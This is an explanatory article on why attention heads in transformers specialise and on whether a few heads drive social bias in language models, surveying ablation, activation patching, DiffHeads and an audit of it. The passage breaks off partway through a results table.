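# Why attention heads specialise: the missing theory and how interpretability research works without it

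## What is an attention head, and what does it mean to say that one specialises?

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Each layer contains many heads working in parallel, and each head determines what information to copy and from which earlier pieces of the text. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained models work internally, often report that a few heads are largely responsible for a behaviour. For example, one head might let a model repeat a phrase from earlier in a document, while a handful might tilt its answers towards a stereotype about old people or immigrants. A systematic tilt of that kind is a social bias, and a bias head is one that a study identifies as contributing a disproportionate share of it.

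No theory explains why those heads do it and the ones next to them don't. How much this matters depends on what "specialise" means, and people use the word in several senses. The arithmetic of a head is short and helps to distinguish them.

### The arithmetic of a head

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector. The vector goes through the layers in order. Each layer has two parts, an attention block and a feedforward network, and each part adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it. So at any depth, the vector is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies it by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.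 The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

The attention block is where information moves between tokens. Write $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$ as it enters the layer. Each head $h$ has four matrices of its own, called query, key, value and output. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, the head computes

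$$a^{h}_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q^h)\,(x_j W_K^h)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}^h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a^{h}_{ij}\; x_j\, W_V^h W_O^h .$$

The left-hand formula determines how much the head reads from each token. The query matrix transforms the current token's vector, the key matrix transforms each candidate token's vector, and the dot product of the two results is a matching score. Dividing by the square root of $d_h$, the number of dimensions the head works in, keeps the scores in a sensible range. Softmax then converts them into positive attention weights that add up to one. The right-hand formula determines what the head copies. The value and output matrices transform each token's vector, and the head sums the results, weighting each by its attention weight.

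The heads of a layer do this side by side, and the layer simply adds their outputs to the residual stream:

$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathrm{head}^h_i .$$

Language models have many attention heads. Qwen-2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers with 28 heads each, or 784 in all. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 in all. A claim that five heads drive a bias in one of these models therefore concerns roughly half a percent of its heads.

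### Interchangeable parts

An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, and the order of addition doesn't change the sum. If head 3 and head 17 of a layer are swapped, each with all four of its matrices, the layer computes exactly what it did before for every possible input. This is called permutation symmetry, and Li and Shen (2026) write it out in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. Llama-2-7B, an older model with 32 heads per layer, has 32! (about 2.6 × 10³⁵) possible head orderings in each layer, and all of them give the same model.

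Newer models don't change this much. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that rotary position encoding, the usual way for current models to mark the order of tokens, rules out many of the changes one could otherwise make inside a head without altering its function, but heads can still be swapped. Grouped attention, used in both Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, restricts these swaps somewhat. Several heads share key and value matrices to save memory, and *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) points out that heads can then be swapped only within their sharing group.

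Specialisation is puzzling because the heads in a layer start out symmetric. Every head's starting weights come from the same random distribution, and nothing in the architecture assigns one head to grammar and another to names. Any roles the heads have after training must come from the training data, the learning process and their random starting weights.

Layers, unlike the heads within them, run in sequence, so swapping two layers generally changes the model, and a head in layer 2 cannot use anything that layer 20 computes for the same prediction. A head's depth can therefore explain something about what it does, but its number within the layer cannot. Bar-Shalom and colleagues took a per-head score that other researchers had designed to detect hallucinations and computed it for one hallucinated token in Llama-2-7B and in Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. Head 13 in layer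 30 scored near the maximum in Llama and near zero in Mistral, and the correlation over all 1,024 matched positions was 0.04. Two companies trained these models separately, so the mismatch has more than one possible cause, but it does show that the label "layer 30, head 13" identifies where a head is and not what it does.

### Removing a head, or replacing what it says

The basic experiment on a head is ablation, which some papers call masking. Researchers run the model with the head's output removed and see what changes. They can remove the output in several ways. Zero ablation sets it to zero, while mean ablation sets it to the head's average output over a set of prompts. Zero ablation is simpler, but Ferrando and colleagues warn that it can push the network into states that never arise in normal use, in which case the damage is poor evidence of what the head normally does.

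Activation patching is more targeted. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the same question about an old man and a young man, then reruns one prompt with the head's output replaced by its output from the other. If the answer shifts, that head carries some of the difference between the prompts.

A toy example with invented numbers illustrates what such experiments can show. A model reads a question that doesn't contain enough information to settle the answer. It could give a stereotyped answer or a neutral one, and the stereotyped answer leads by 1.2 logits. Because the residual stream is a sum and the final step is a matrix multiplication, this lead can be split into a contribution from each component of the model. Strictly, this requires holding fixed a rescaling step just before the end. Suppose head A contributes 0.9, head B contributes 0.2,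 and everything else together contributes 0.1.

If we remove A and nothing else reacts, the lead falls to 0.3. The odds of the stereotyped answer over the neutral one drop from about 3.3:1 to about 1.35:1, so removing this one head eliminates most of the bias on this question.

The size of the drop depends on how one removes A. If A adds 0.5 to the same lead on an average prompt, mean ablation removes only the 0.4 by which A's contribution here exceeds that average, and the lead drops to 0.8. The calculation also assumes that nothing else reacts, but later layers use A's output and sometimes compensate for its loss.

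Even if the experiment goes cleanly, it shows only that A matters for this answer, not why A has that role. If A swapped places with its neighbour, the 0.9 would come from a different position, but the model would behave the same. If the model were trained again from another random start, some other head might supply the 0.9, or five heads might supply 0.18 each. The ablation result fits all of these possibilities equally well because it describes one finished model, not how training produced it.

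### Four claims that go under one name

When someone writes that a head "specialises" in something, they may mean any of the following:

1. Heads differ. Their weights or their attention patterns are not alike.
2. A head matters for a behaviour. Take it away, or patch it, and the behaviour changes.
3. A head has one function. It does this job and no other.
4. Training explains why it has that function. Some account of the learning process says how the role arose and why it went to this head.

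None of these implies the next. Two heads can have very different attention patterns even if the model predicts equally well without either. A head can matter for a stereotyped answer because it does something very general, like carrying the subject of the sentence forward, in which case "bias head" is a poor description of it. To show that a head has only one function, a researcher has to search a wide range of text for others and find none. Some heads are polysemantic, meaning that they do several unrelated things depending on context. Even a head with a single, fully understood function could have acquired it by chance.

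*Differentiation* means that heads in a layer come to have different weights or attention patterns, whether or not the difference is useful. *Specialisation* means, more strongly, that different heads come to serve different functions that help the model's predictions, though a head may have more than one function.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) shows the difference between differentiation and specialisation in a small model with two layers and no feedforward networks. The researchers tracked an estimate of each head's complexity through training, which is roughly how precisely its weights must be set for the model to keep its accuracy. The heads differentiated, in that their curves started out similar and then diverged, with heads of the same functional type following similar curves.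 Two heads of the same type finished with nearly identical scores, and these separated only when the researchers repeated the measurement on computer code. Removing each head in turn confirmed the split, since one mattered more for patterns full of punctuation and special characters. The overall complexity scores had hidden this division of labour, and the researchers needed both the data and the effect on predictions to see it.

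Many papers use "specialisation" to mean only differentiation, or how much heads differ from one another. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) scores "specialization" by how distinct the heads' average attention patterns are, from 0 for similar patterns to 1 for completely unrelated patterns. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) uses the cosine similarity between heads, which measures whether two vectors point the same way. Both are good measures of differentiation, but heads can differ greatly even if half of them do nothing useful.

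*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) describes one of its theorems as showing that each head plays "its own unique role". The theorem proves that if the heads in a layer all have different query-key products, no reweighted combination of the other heads' outputs can exactly reproduce one head's contribution on every input. This is an algebraic result that holds even for untrained heads with random weights. It doesn't show whether removing a head would hurt the model's performance in practice, and often it wouldn't.

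### Where the idea came from

The idea that individual heads specialise took hold in 2019. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined the 144 heads of BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in blanked-out words and whose heads can attend to words on either side. For each head, they took the word that received the most attention from a given word and checked whether a particular grammatical relation linked the two. One head connected determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for always guessing the next word. Another connected direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for the best guess at a fixed distance.

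Those are striking numbers for a model that nobody had taught grammar. But the same table shows that no head was good at grammar overall (the best scored 34.5%, against 26.3% for a trivial rule). A single head also scored best on four different relations, which doesn't fit well with the idea that each head has one function. These grammar tests were purely observational, measuring where the attention went and not what the model would lose without the head. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) still uses this approach. It scores small BERT models by how well their best head recovers grammatical structure, and examines whether such heads appear abruptly once there is enough training data.

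In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) identified three kinds of head in translation models: positional heads, which put their greatest weight on an adjacent token at least 90% of the time; syntactic heads, which track a grammatical relation clearly better than guessing from position would; and a head in the first layer that points to the rarest words in the sentence. They then removed heads by attaching a gate to each of the 48 in the encoder, the half of the model that reads the source sentence, and continuing training with a penalty for every open gate. With 38 heads removed, the model lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard score of translation quality. The heads with clear positional and syntactic functions were the last to be removed. Some of the remaining heads had several functions at once.

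In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) tested how many heads a model needs. They removed the 96 encoder heads of a large translation model one at a time. Only eight removals made a statistically significant difference to translation quality, and four of those eight improved it. When they removed many heads together, about 20% of the translation model's heads and about 40% of BERT's could go without noticeable loss, but performance fell sharply beyond that. A head that looks useless when removed alone may therefore be doing something that other heads can cover, as long as those heads remain.

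The 20% figure is much lower than the 38 out of 48 heads that Voita and colleagues removed. A likely reason is that Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder while they pruned, so the remaining heads could adjust, whereas Michel and colleagues switched heads off in a finished model. Michel and colleagues also pruned every type of attention in the model, including the layers linking the encoder and decoder, which turned out to be by far the most sensitive to pruning.

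Michel and colleagues also found that differences in importance between heads developed during training. They repeated the pruning at successive points in the training of a smaller model. In the first two passes through the data, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, which suggests that most of them mattered about equally. By the tenth pass, up to 40% of heads could be removed with only a modest drop in performance.

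Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe this period as a shift from looking at attention maps to intervening on heads, prompted partly by findings that very different attention patterns can yield the same prediction. (Their summary has Voita and colleagues ranking positional heads among the least important. The original paper puts them among the most important.)

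The best-known kind of head is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied in detail in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. It continues a repeated pattern: if "A B" occurred earlier and the current token is A, the head raises the score (logit) of B. They defined an induction head by two tests on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one, and its output must raise the logit of that token. The mechanism requires two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies into each token some information about the token before it, and the later head uses that information to find the token that followed the earlier A.

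Olsson and colleagues found that these heads form in a short window early in training, just when models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Removing the heads from small models took away much of that ability. For large models, they acknowledged that their evidence was mostly correlational. A follow-up, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removed induction heads from somewhat larger models and tested the models on artificial token sequences. Models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance and a 3-billion-parameter model did far worse, while removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect.

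Engineers now build on the idea that heads specialise. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) starts from the finding that only a few "retrieval heads" fetch relevant content from far back in a text, and saves memory by letting all the other heads discard distant tokens. Such a method requires the division of labour to be stable in the model it is applied to, but it doesn't require an explanation of why those particular heads became retrieval heads.

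## What is the evidence that a few heads drive a bias?

Since 2020, researchers have looked for the heads behind social biases, as others have for grammar and copying. They have scored heads by several quite different methods, in models from under 100 million to 9 billion parameters, and most report that a small share of the heads accounts for a large share of the measured bias. This agreement is the best argument that a few heads drive a bias, because the methods don't all have the same weaknesses.

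### Swapping one word

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) adapts a technique from causal statistics to language models. The technique splits the effect of a treatment into the part that passes through an intermediate step and the part that doesn't. For example, a drug might affect a disease directly, and also indirectly by causing headaches that patients treat with aspirin, which itself affects the disease. In the language model, the treatment is changing one word and the intermediate step is an attention head.

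GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 heads, reads "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". If "she" is the nurse, a natural continuation is "was caring", and if "she" is the farmer, it is "was screaming". The bias measure $y$ is the probability of "was screaming" divided by the probability of "was caring", so a low value means that the model leans towards the stereotype of the female nurse. Changing "she" to "he" shifts this ratio. To find how much of the shift passes through one head $h$, the researchers left "she" in the prompt but gave the head the attention weights it would have had on "he":

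$$\text{indirect effect of } h = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y(\text{prompt with she, attention of } h \text{ from he})}{y(\text{prompt with she})} - 1\right].$$

This is activation patching, applied to where the head reads and not to what it copies.

A few heads, mostly in the middle layers, had much larger effects than the rest. Patching ten of them matched the effect of patching all 144, and the first six the selection procedure picked were in layers 4 and 5. A copy of the model with random weights did not show this pattern, so training must have produced it.

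The figure of ten heads out of 144 somewhat overstates how concentrated the effect is. Many of the other heads reduced the effect, so the ten strongest could match the net total even though the rest also had effects. Of the top three heads, one attended to the stereotypical candidate for the pronoun, another to the words just after that candidate, and the third to the anti-stereotypical candidate. Earlier work had linked one of the three to working out which noun a pronoun refers to. Such a head is useful in any sentence with a pronoun, and it may simply pass on a stereotype that originates elsewhere.

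The heads also vary between models. *What Changed?* (2022) applied the same analysis to models after debiasing and further training, and found the top heads in different layers from one model to the next.

### A bias score for every head

Patching heads one at a time is slow. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Bias A-head?*, scored all the heads at once with a device from Michel and colleagues: multiply each head's output by a number $m_h$, normally 1, and calculate how the bias would respond to a small change in that number. Their measure of bias was the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which compares how close the model's vectors for words like "emotional" or "doctor" lie to its vectors for female and male words. The bias score of a head is then

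$$b_h = \frac{\partial\, |\mathrm{SEAT}|}{\partial\, m_h}.$$

If the score is positive, turning the head down slightly reduces the bias. In BERT, 45 of the 144 heads had positive scores. Most scores were close to zero, and a few were much higher.

The score is a slope, so it only predicts what removing a head would do. Yang and colleagues tested that prediction by masking heads. Masking the three highest-scoring heads lowered bias, as measured by SEAT, from 1.35 to 1.21, while masking three random heads barely changed it, at 1.36. Masking the three heads with the most negative scores raised it to 1.39. If the score only identified heads whose removal damages the model, it would be unlikely to predict both the fall and the rise.

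But the effect is modest, about 10% of the original bias. Masking all 45 positive heads did not lower the SEAT score any further, and it damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text much more.

Yang and colleagues also risked circularity by using SEAT both to choose the heads and to judge the result, so they repeated the test with a second metric. It measures how much more strongly the model associates a word with "she" than with "he" when it fills in a blank. Masking the top 15 heads cut the bias linking women with arts over mathematics from 1.23 to 0.71, but the bias linking women with family over career fell only from 1.39 to 1.28. Masking all 45 heads raised the career bias to 1.57, above its starting value. The heads chosen with SEAT therefore affect other measures of gender bias, but not all of them and not reliably.

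Yang and colleagues also examined the attention itself. They took sentences such as "women are emotional" from a Reddit forum and swapped the gender. In the high-scoring heads, the stereotyped word attended significantly more to the gendered word in the original sentence than in the swapped one. The other heads showed no significant difference.

### DiffHeads, step by step

These early studies used small models and fixed sentences. The most prominent evidence on chat models comes from *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025), whose method is called DiffHeads.

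They started with 2,516 questions about race, gender, occupation, religion, age and culture, such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. They put each question to the model in two ways, with an instruction to answer directly without any reasoning and with an instruction to think step by step. A second language model, the judge, then labelled every answer fair or unfair. Across eight models, the judge labelled an average of 51.8% of direct answers unfair, compared with 9.4% of step-by-step answers.

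The next stage scores each head separately on the fair and the unfair answers. In the notation of Han and colleagues, the score is

$$S_h = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\Big[\big(W_{O}^{h}\, z_r^{h}\big)^{\top}\,\bar v_{\mathrm{ref}}\Big]_+^{2}.$$

$R$ is the set of token positions in the answer, and $W_O^h z_r^h$ is what the head adds to the residual stream at position $r$. The reference vector $\bar v_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is an average over the first few tokens of the answer. The dot product measures how far the head pushes in the direction of $\bar v_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the bracket replaces negative values with zero, and the square gives extra weight to strong pushes. Suppose a head's dot products on three tokens are 2, 1 and −3. Its score is (4 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 1.67, because the −3, a strong push in the opposite direction, is replaced with zero.

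This formula picks up heads that write in the direction of the answer's opening words, whatever those are. Fairness enters only when one compares the two sets of answers. These sets are less closely matched than two versions of a sentence that differ in one pronoun, which is one reason *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) audits this design in depth.

Han and colleagues then standardise the scores within each layer to make layers comparable, and rank all the heads. The diagram of their method shows them selecting heads that rank in the top $k$ for unfair answers but not for fair ones, though their formula includes all of the top $k$. Finally, they set the outputs of the selected heads to zero while the model generates its answers. The table gives the percentage of direct answers that the judge found unfair. In the two-turn version, the model receives the question in two parts.

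| Model and setting | Unmodified | Random heads masked | Selected heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, one turn | 57.93 | 68.07 | 28.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one turn | 31.73 | 27.67 | 10.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two turns | 47.53 | 65.87 | 18.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, two turns | 83.07 | 85.27 | 53.60 |

These drops are large. Masking random heads never produces a drop close to this size, and in three of the four settings it makes the answers less fair. If we take the unfairness measure at face value, this is strong evidence that the selected heads matter for the behaviour.

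The masked heads evidently affect more than the bias. Han and colleagues say that masking them leaves the models' usefulness intact, but Llama's score on MMLU-CF, a test of general knowledge, fell from 58.75 to 52.10, and its score on school mathematics fell from 86.28 to 82.11. Qwen lost about two points on each.

The other complication is that the judge's instructions treat a refusal to choose between the two groups as fair and a clear choice as unfair. In one of the paper's examples, the judge labels an answer "unfair" when it reports research that women more often take on caregiving. A head that only helps the model commit to one of two options would therefore look like a bias head on this test, even if it carried no stereotype.

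### Other ways to pick the heads

The simplest way to score a head is to remove it and measure the bias again. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023) did this for every head in six models in *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers*. They prompted each model with sentences about different groups and measured how toxic the continuations were. They then added up each group's distance from the mean toxicity to get the bias. If continuations about one group have an average toxicity of 0.6 and those about another 0.8, each is 0.1 from the mean, so the bias is 0.2. A head's score is the bias with the head minus the bias without it.

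Zayed and colleagues removed the heads that contributed most to bias, but exempted those most important for predicting ordinary text, about 30% of the heads in most models. They chose the heads on one set of prompts and tested on another, which guards against picking heads that only fit the test. The reduction in gender bias ranged from 8% in Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) to 39.5% in a small GPT-Neo model.

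They also found heads that affected several biases. One GPT-2 head worsened all five kinds they measured: gender, race, religion, nationality and sexual orientation. This head might encode a general tendency to stereotype. But since they defined bias through toxicity, a head that makes the model's language harsher overall could widen all five gaps even if it encodes nothing about any group.

Scoring heads one at a time misses how they interact. For example, removing either of two heads might reduce bias, while removing both might not. In *Attention Pruning*, Dasu, Rashid and colleagues (2025) searched over sets of heads instead. A model with $N$ heads has $2^N$ possible sets, so they used simulated annealing, a search that starts from a random set, repeatedly adds or drops one head, and sometimes accepts a worse set to avoid getting stuck. Testing one set on a large model takes minutes, so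 they trained small neural networks to predict the results. Gender bias fell by up to 40%, and in four of six models the search found sets that beat the best earlier pruning method on both fairness and text prediction.

This is good engineering, but it makes the idea of *the* bias heads less clear, because the search finds one set that works well without ruling out others that would work equally well.

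In *BiasGym*, Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) created a bias so that they could trace it. They added a new token for an invented country to the vocabulary and trained it on 500 short paragraphs in which people from that country had some stereotyped trait, such as always being late. Training changed only the token's own vectors. They then scored each head by how much its output favoured the stereotyped answer over a neutral one, measured in logits.

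To test the heads, they removed 12 of them from the original model and asked it about real countries, with a judge model rating the answers for stereotyping from 0 to 3. The 12 were heads that the search had found only with the help of the invented token. In Llama-3.2-3B the rating fell from 1.34 to 0.91, compared with 1.19 for removing 12 random heads. In Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 1.49 to 1.14, but random removal already brought it down to 1.22. The selected heads did better than random ones in all five models. Still, random removal achieved between 30% and 77% of the same reduction, so a good part of the effect comes from removing heads at all. Without a random comparison, this would be invisible. (*From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (2026), which ablates heads to study gender in machine translation, includes one too.)

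BiasGym's larger headline reductions in bias, such as from 1.34 to 0.38 in Llama-3.2-3B, come from combining head removal with a prompt that tells the model to avoid stereotypes. The prompt alone lowered the score to 0.62.

Islam and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They recorded the outputs of 30 heads while the model processed the invented country, then inserted them into the original model as it answered questions about real countries. Stereotyping rose from 1.34 to 1.82, close to the 2.00 of the model with the invented country. This is some of the best evidence in the literature, because breaking a model can lower a bias score by accident but is much less likely to raise it towards a particular target. Islam and colleagues conclude that stereotypes run through a localised "bias circuit". But the heads' weights never changed in this experiment, and the new stereotype came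 from the token's vectors, which the heads passed on.

Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, asked what other information such heads carry. Jahan used minimal pairs, sentences identical except for "he" or "she", and ranked heads by how sensitive the model's loss was to their attention weights. Jahan then either set the top 20 heads to zero or removed only the four directions in each head's output that changed most with the pronoun, and compared the results.

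On GPT-2, the two treatments reduced the gap between the pronouns by similar amounts, from 15.34 to 10.50 and 9.78 respectively. But zeroing whole heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, by 35%, while the narrower treatment raised it by 6%. So these heads mostly do things other than distinguish "he" from "she".

Jahan ranked the heads, estimated the directions and measured the gap on the same sentences, so the improvement may not carry over to other sentences. On StereoSet, a separate benchmark of stereotyped sentences, the preference for stereotypes rose slightly in BERT, GPT-2 and a compressed version of GPT-2. Jahan acknowledges this and claims to offer candidate locations, "not a causal explanation".

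The least encouraging result comes from *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026), which studied GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B. D'Souza trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to tell stereotyped from anti-stereotyped sentences using the heads' outputs. It was right 73% of the time for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama. Its accuracy fell to chance when D'Souza removed either the most informative 20% or so of the heads from its input or about 5% of the individual numbers, or neurons, in the heads' outputs.

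The stereotype score barely changed when D'Souza switched off the top neurons inside the models themselves, even though the previous result looks like localisation. On a scale where 50 means no preference, the score fell from 58.22 to 57.68 in Llama and from 55.97 to 55.85 in GPT-2. D'Souza attributes this to redundancy, since the stereotype is already readable from the token vectors before any head acts and can reach the output by other routes. The experiment removed neurons rather than whole heads, so it doesn't refute the other studies. But it shows that finding information in a component is much weaker evidence than changing the model's behaviour by removing that component.

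### How few is a few?

The studies also mean different things by a small set of heads.

| Study | Set of heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 3 of 144, masked in BERT | 2% |
| Vig and colleagues | 10 of 144, matching the effect of all heads in GPT-2 small | 7% |
| Jahan | 20 of 144 in BERT and GPT-2, 20 of 72 in their compressed versions | 14% to 28% |
| Islam and colleagues | up to 180 of 1,024, to reduce a wide range of stereotypes in Mistral-7B | 18% |
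| D'Souza | heads whose removal reduces the probe to guessing | about 20% |

A bias is strikingly concentrated if it depends on 2% of a model's heads, but not if it depends on 28%. Most of these numbers also depend on how many heads the researcher chose to remove. Islam and colleagues went as high as 180 because the stereotyping kept falling as they removed more. The studies provide fairly good evidence that heads contribute very unequally to measured bias, but much less reason to think that a natural boundary separates the bias heads from the rest.

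### Dormant heads as an explanation

Unlike the others, Han and colleagues propose an explanation, which they call the *bias-head dormancy hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, certain heads in the last layer hold stereotyped associations learned from the training data. The model relies on these heads when it has to answer directly, but when it reasons step by step, it uses other heads and the bias heads stay largely dormant.

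They tested the idea by masking heads in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B. Masking heads linked to unfair answers changed the unfairness score by up to 18 points under direct prompts and up to 60 under step-by-step prompts, whereas masking heads linked to fair answers changed it by at most 2 and 7 points respectively.

The plot shows only the absolute change, which hides its direction. If these heads generate bias, masking them should make the answers fairer, but according to the accompanying text, masking raised unfairness. The test's design doesn't reveal the direction either, because it used 100 questions that the model had answered fairly, where unfairness could only go up, and 100 that it had answered unfairly, where it could only go down.

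The effect sizes also fit the hypothesis poorly. If the same heads are involved under both kinds of prompt, it is odd that removing them has a larger effect on step-by-step answers, when they are supposed to be dormant. If the researchers picked heads separately for each kind of prompt and found different ones, then step-by-step answers have influential heads of their own, and the test doesn't show any head becoming dormant.

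*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to doubt the dormancy hypothesis. The researchers measured how strongly models associate 40 occupations with men or women, first with no task instructions and then with various prompts. Under step-by-step prompting, the correlation with the original biases was at least 0.97. The bias could still have weakened, because a high correlation only shows that the same occupations lean the same way. But if the heads that produce the stereotypes had become inactive and others had taken over, we might expect the pattern to change, and it hardly did. The models and task were different, so this is evidence against the hypothesis but doesn't refute it.

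Even if the hypothesis is entirely correct, it would identify only which heads are active under which prompt. That would help predict when a model will give biased answers, but it wouldn't explain why those heads acquired the role, because heads start out interchangeable and the hypothesis would fit just as well if other heads in the layer had acquired it.

Training data explains why the model is biased at all, and Vig and colleagues support this with their finding that gender effects were much smaller in untrained GPT-2 than in the trained model. But it doesn't explain why only some heads would carry the bias, because all 28 heads in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B learned from the same text. If five of them picked up the stereotypes and the other 23 didn't, something besides the text must have made the difference. None of these experiments could identify it, because they all begin with a model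 whose heads already have their roles.

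## Do the bias-head findings survive controls?

Every method for finding bias heads starts with a score, and the usual evidence that the score measures bias is that removing the high-scoring heads lowers a bias metric. But the score might pick up something that accompanies biased answers, such as their length, and the metric might fall because removing heads damages the model. In November 2026, S. M. Seefat Alam of the Bangladesh University of Engineering and Technology published *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, an audit of DiffHeads that tests for both problems.

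Alam rebuilt the method on the two models that Han and colleagues had used, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts told the model to play a role and choose between two groups. Alam used 60 questions to find the heads and 80 others to test what happens without them. Alam classified the answers with a set of rules instead of a judge model. An answer is unfair if it commits to one group, fair if it declines or hedges, and unclassifiable otherwise.

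The behaviour that DiffHeads tries to explain is real. On Qwen, 80.0% of direct answers were unfair, compared with 22.5% of step-by-step answers. On Llama, the rates were 77.8% and 16.7%. The explanation in terms of heads held up much less well.

### Response length as a rival explanation

Models tend to give shorter answers when they pick a group than when they decline to. Qwen's unfair answers averaged 34.5 tokens and its fair ones 104.8, so a head that is more active in short answers would look like a bias head. To check for this, Alam ignored the fairness labels and used the same head scores to compare long answers with short ones, which gave each head a length score. Across all heads, length and bias scores correlated at −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Nine of Qwen's top ten bias heads were also among the ten most strongly associated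 with short answers.

Further checks gave similar results. Scoring only the first 12 tokens of every answer, so that length could not affect the score, made almost no difference once Alam allowed for the answers this excluded. Toning down the role-play strengthened the correlation among direct answers from −0.725 to −0.970, though the correlation weakened when step-by-step answers were included. These results seemed to support Alam's prediction that bias heads are really length heads, but Alam kept testing it.

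But all of this is correlational. If short answers are nearly always unfair, a head that tracks unfairness will also correlate with length. To separate unfairness from length, Alam asked Qwen the same 60 questions with two more prompts, a verbose one that told the model to state its choice and explain it in detail, and a terse one that asked for one short sentence. These prompts produced the long unfair answers and short fair answers that the original data lacked. The ten selected heads stayed the same throughout.

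| Prompt | Correlation of head score with length | Correlation of head score with the "unfair" label |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.679 | +0.780 |
| Step by step | +0.224 | +0.615 |
| Verbose | −0.277 | +0.387 |
| Terse | −0.025 | +0.725 |

The terse prompt is the most informative. Those answers average ten tokens and vary little in length, so a score that measured length should have been nearly constant. Instead it varied a good deal, and closely in step with the label, while length explained about 1% of the variance. (The step-by-step correlation with length means little, because those answers ran into a length cap.)

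The original correlation arose largely because the prompts differ from one another. With all four prompts pooled, the head score correlates with length at −0.758, but average answer length varies about 38-fold between prompts, and their wording differs too. Which prompt the model received explains 64% of the variance in the score, compared with 52% for length and label together. After adjustment for length and label, scores were high for terse answers (about 10 tokens) and step-by-step answers (about 384) but low for verbose answers (about 165), so they don't rise or fall steadily with length. The experiment doesn't show which feature of the prompts matters, because wording, layout and answer format all changed together.

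### Unfair answers and answers that name a group

The score does correlate with the unfair label under every prompt, so perhaps it measures unfairness after all. These data cannot show that, because of how the label works. The rules call an answer unfair only if it names a group. For the 60 terse answers, the counts that Alam gives imply this table:

| | Names a group | Names no group |
|---|---|---|
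| Unfair | 47 | 0 |
| Fair | 1 | 12 |

The phi coefficient measures how closely two yes-or-no properties coincide, with 1 meaning that they always do. Here it is

$$\phi = \frac{47 \times 12 - 0 \times 1}{\sqrt{47 \times 13 \times 48 \times 12}} \approx 0.95 .$$

Only one answer in 60 could distinguish a head that responds to unfairness from one that responds to words like "men" in the answer. Short refusals use phrases like "not determined by gender" without naming the groups, so a head that merely helps the model write group names would score just as high.

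More questions of the same kind wouldn't fix this, since half of the overlap holds by definition. A different way of obtaining answers might, such as comparing the probabilities the model assigns to a fixed list of candidate answers. Alam measured the overlap only for terse answers, and it may be weaker for longer ones, because a long refusal has room to name both groups.

Alam argues that minimal pairs, such as the "he" and "she" sentences Jahan used, have a similar problem. If only the pronoun differs, sensitivity to gender bias and sensitivity to the pronoun look the same. This seems right in principle, but Alam didn't test it on those methods.

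The method is also circular, because the same label selects the heads and scores the result. The judge that Han and colleagues used counts refusals as fair, so the method can select heads that merely help the model commit to an option. Removing those heads produces more refusals, which the same judge counts as less bias. Testing on new questions doesn't fix this, because selection and scoring still share a definition of unfairness. Scoring the result with a metric that defines bias differently, as Yang and colleagues did, would help.

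The score itself is also circular, though to a lesser degree. DiffHeads compares each head's output with a reference vector built from an answer that the heads helped produce.

### What happened when Alam removed the heads

The published description of DiffHeads does not specify several details, including how many heads to take and which layer the reference vector comes from. Alam took the top 20 heads for unfair answers and dropped those that were also in the top 20 for fair answers, which left ten in each model. Alam then repeated the selection with a second interpretation of the reference vector. On Qwen, the two interpretations produced sets that shared only two heads.

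| Model and source of reference vector | Unfairness before | Unfairness after | Unclassifiable answers, of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, final layer | 0.762 | 0.775 | 0 |
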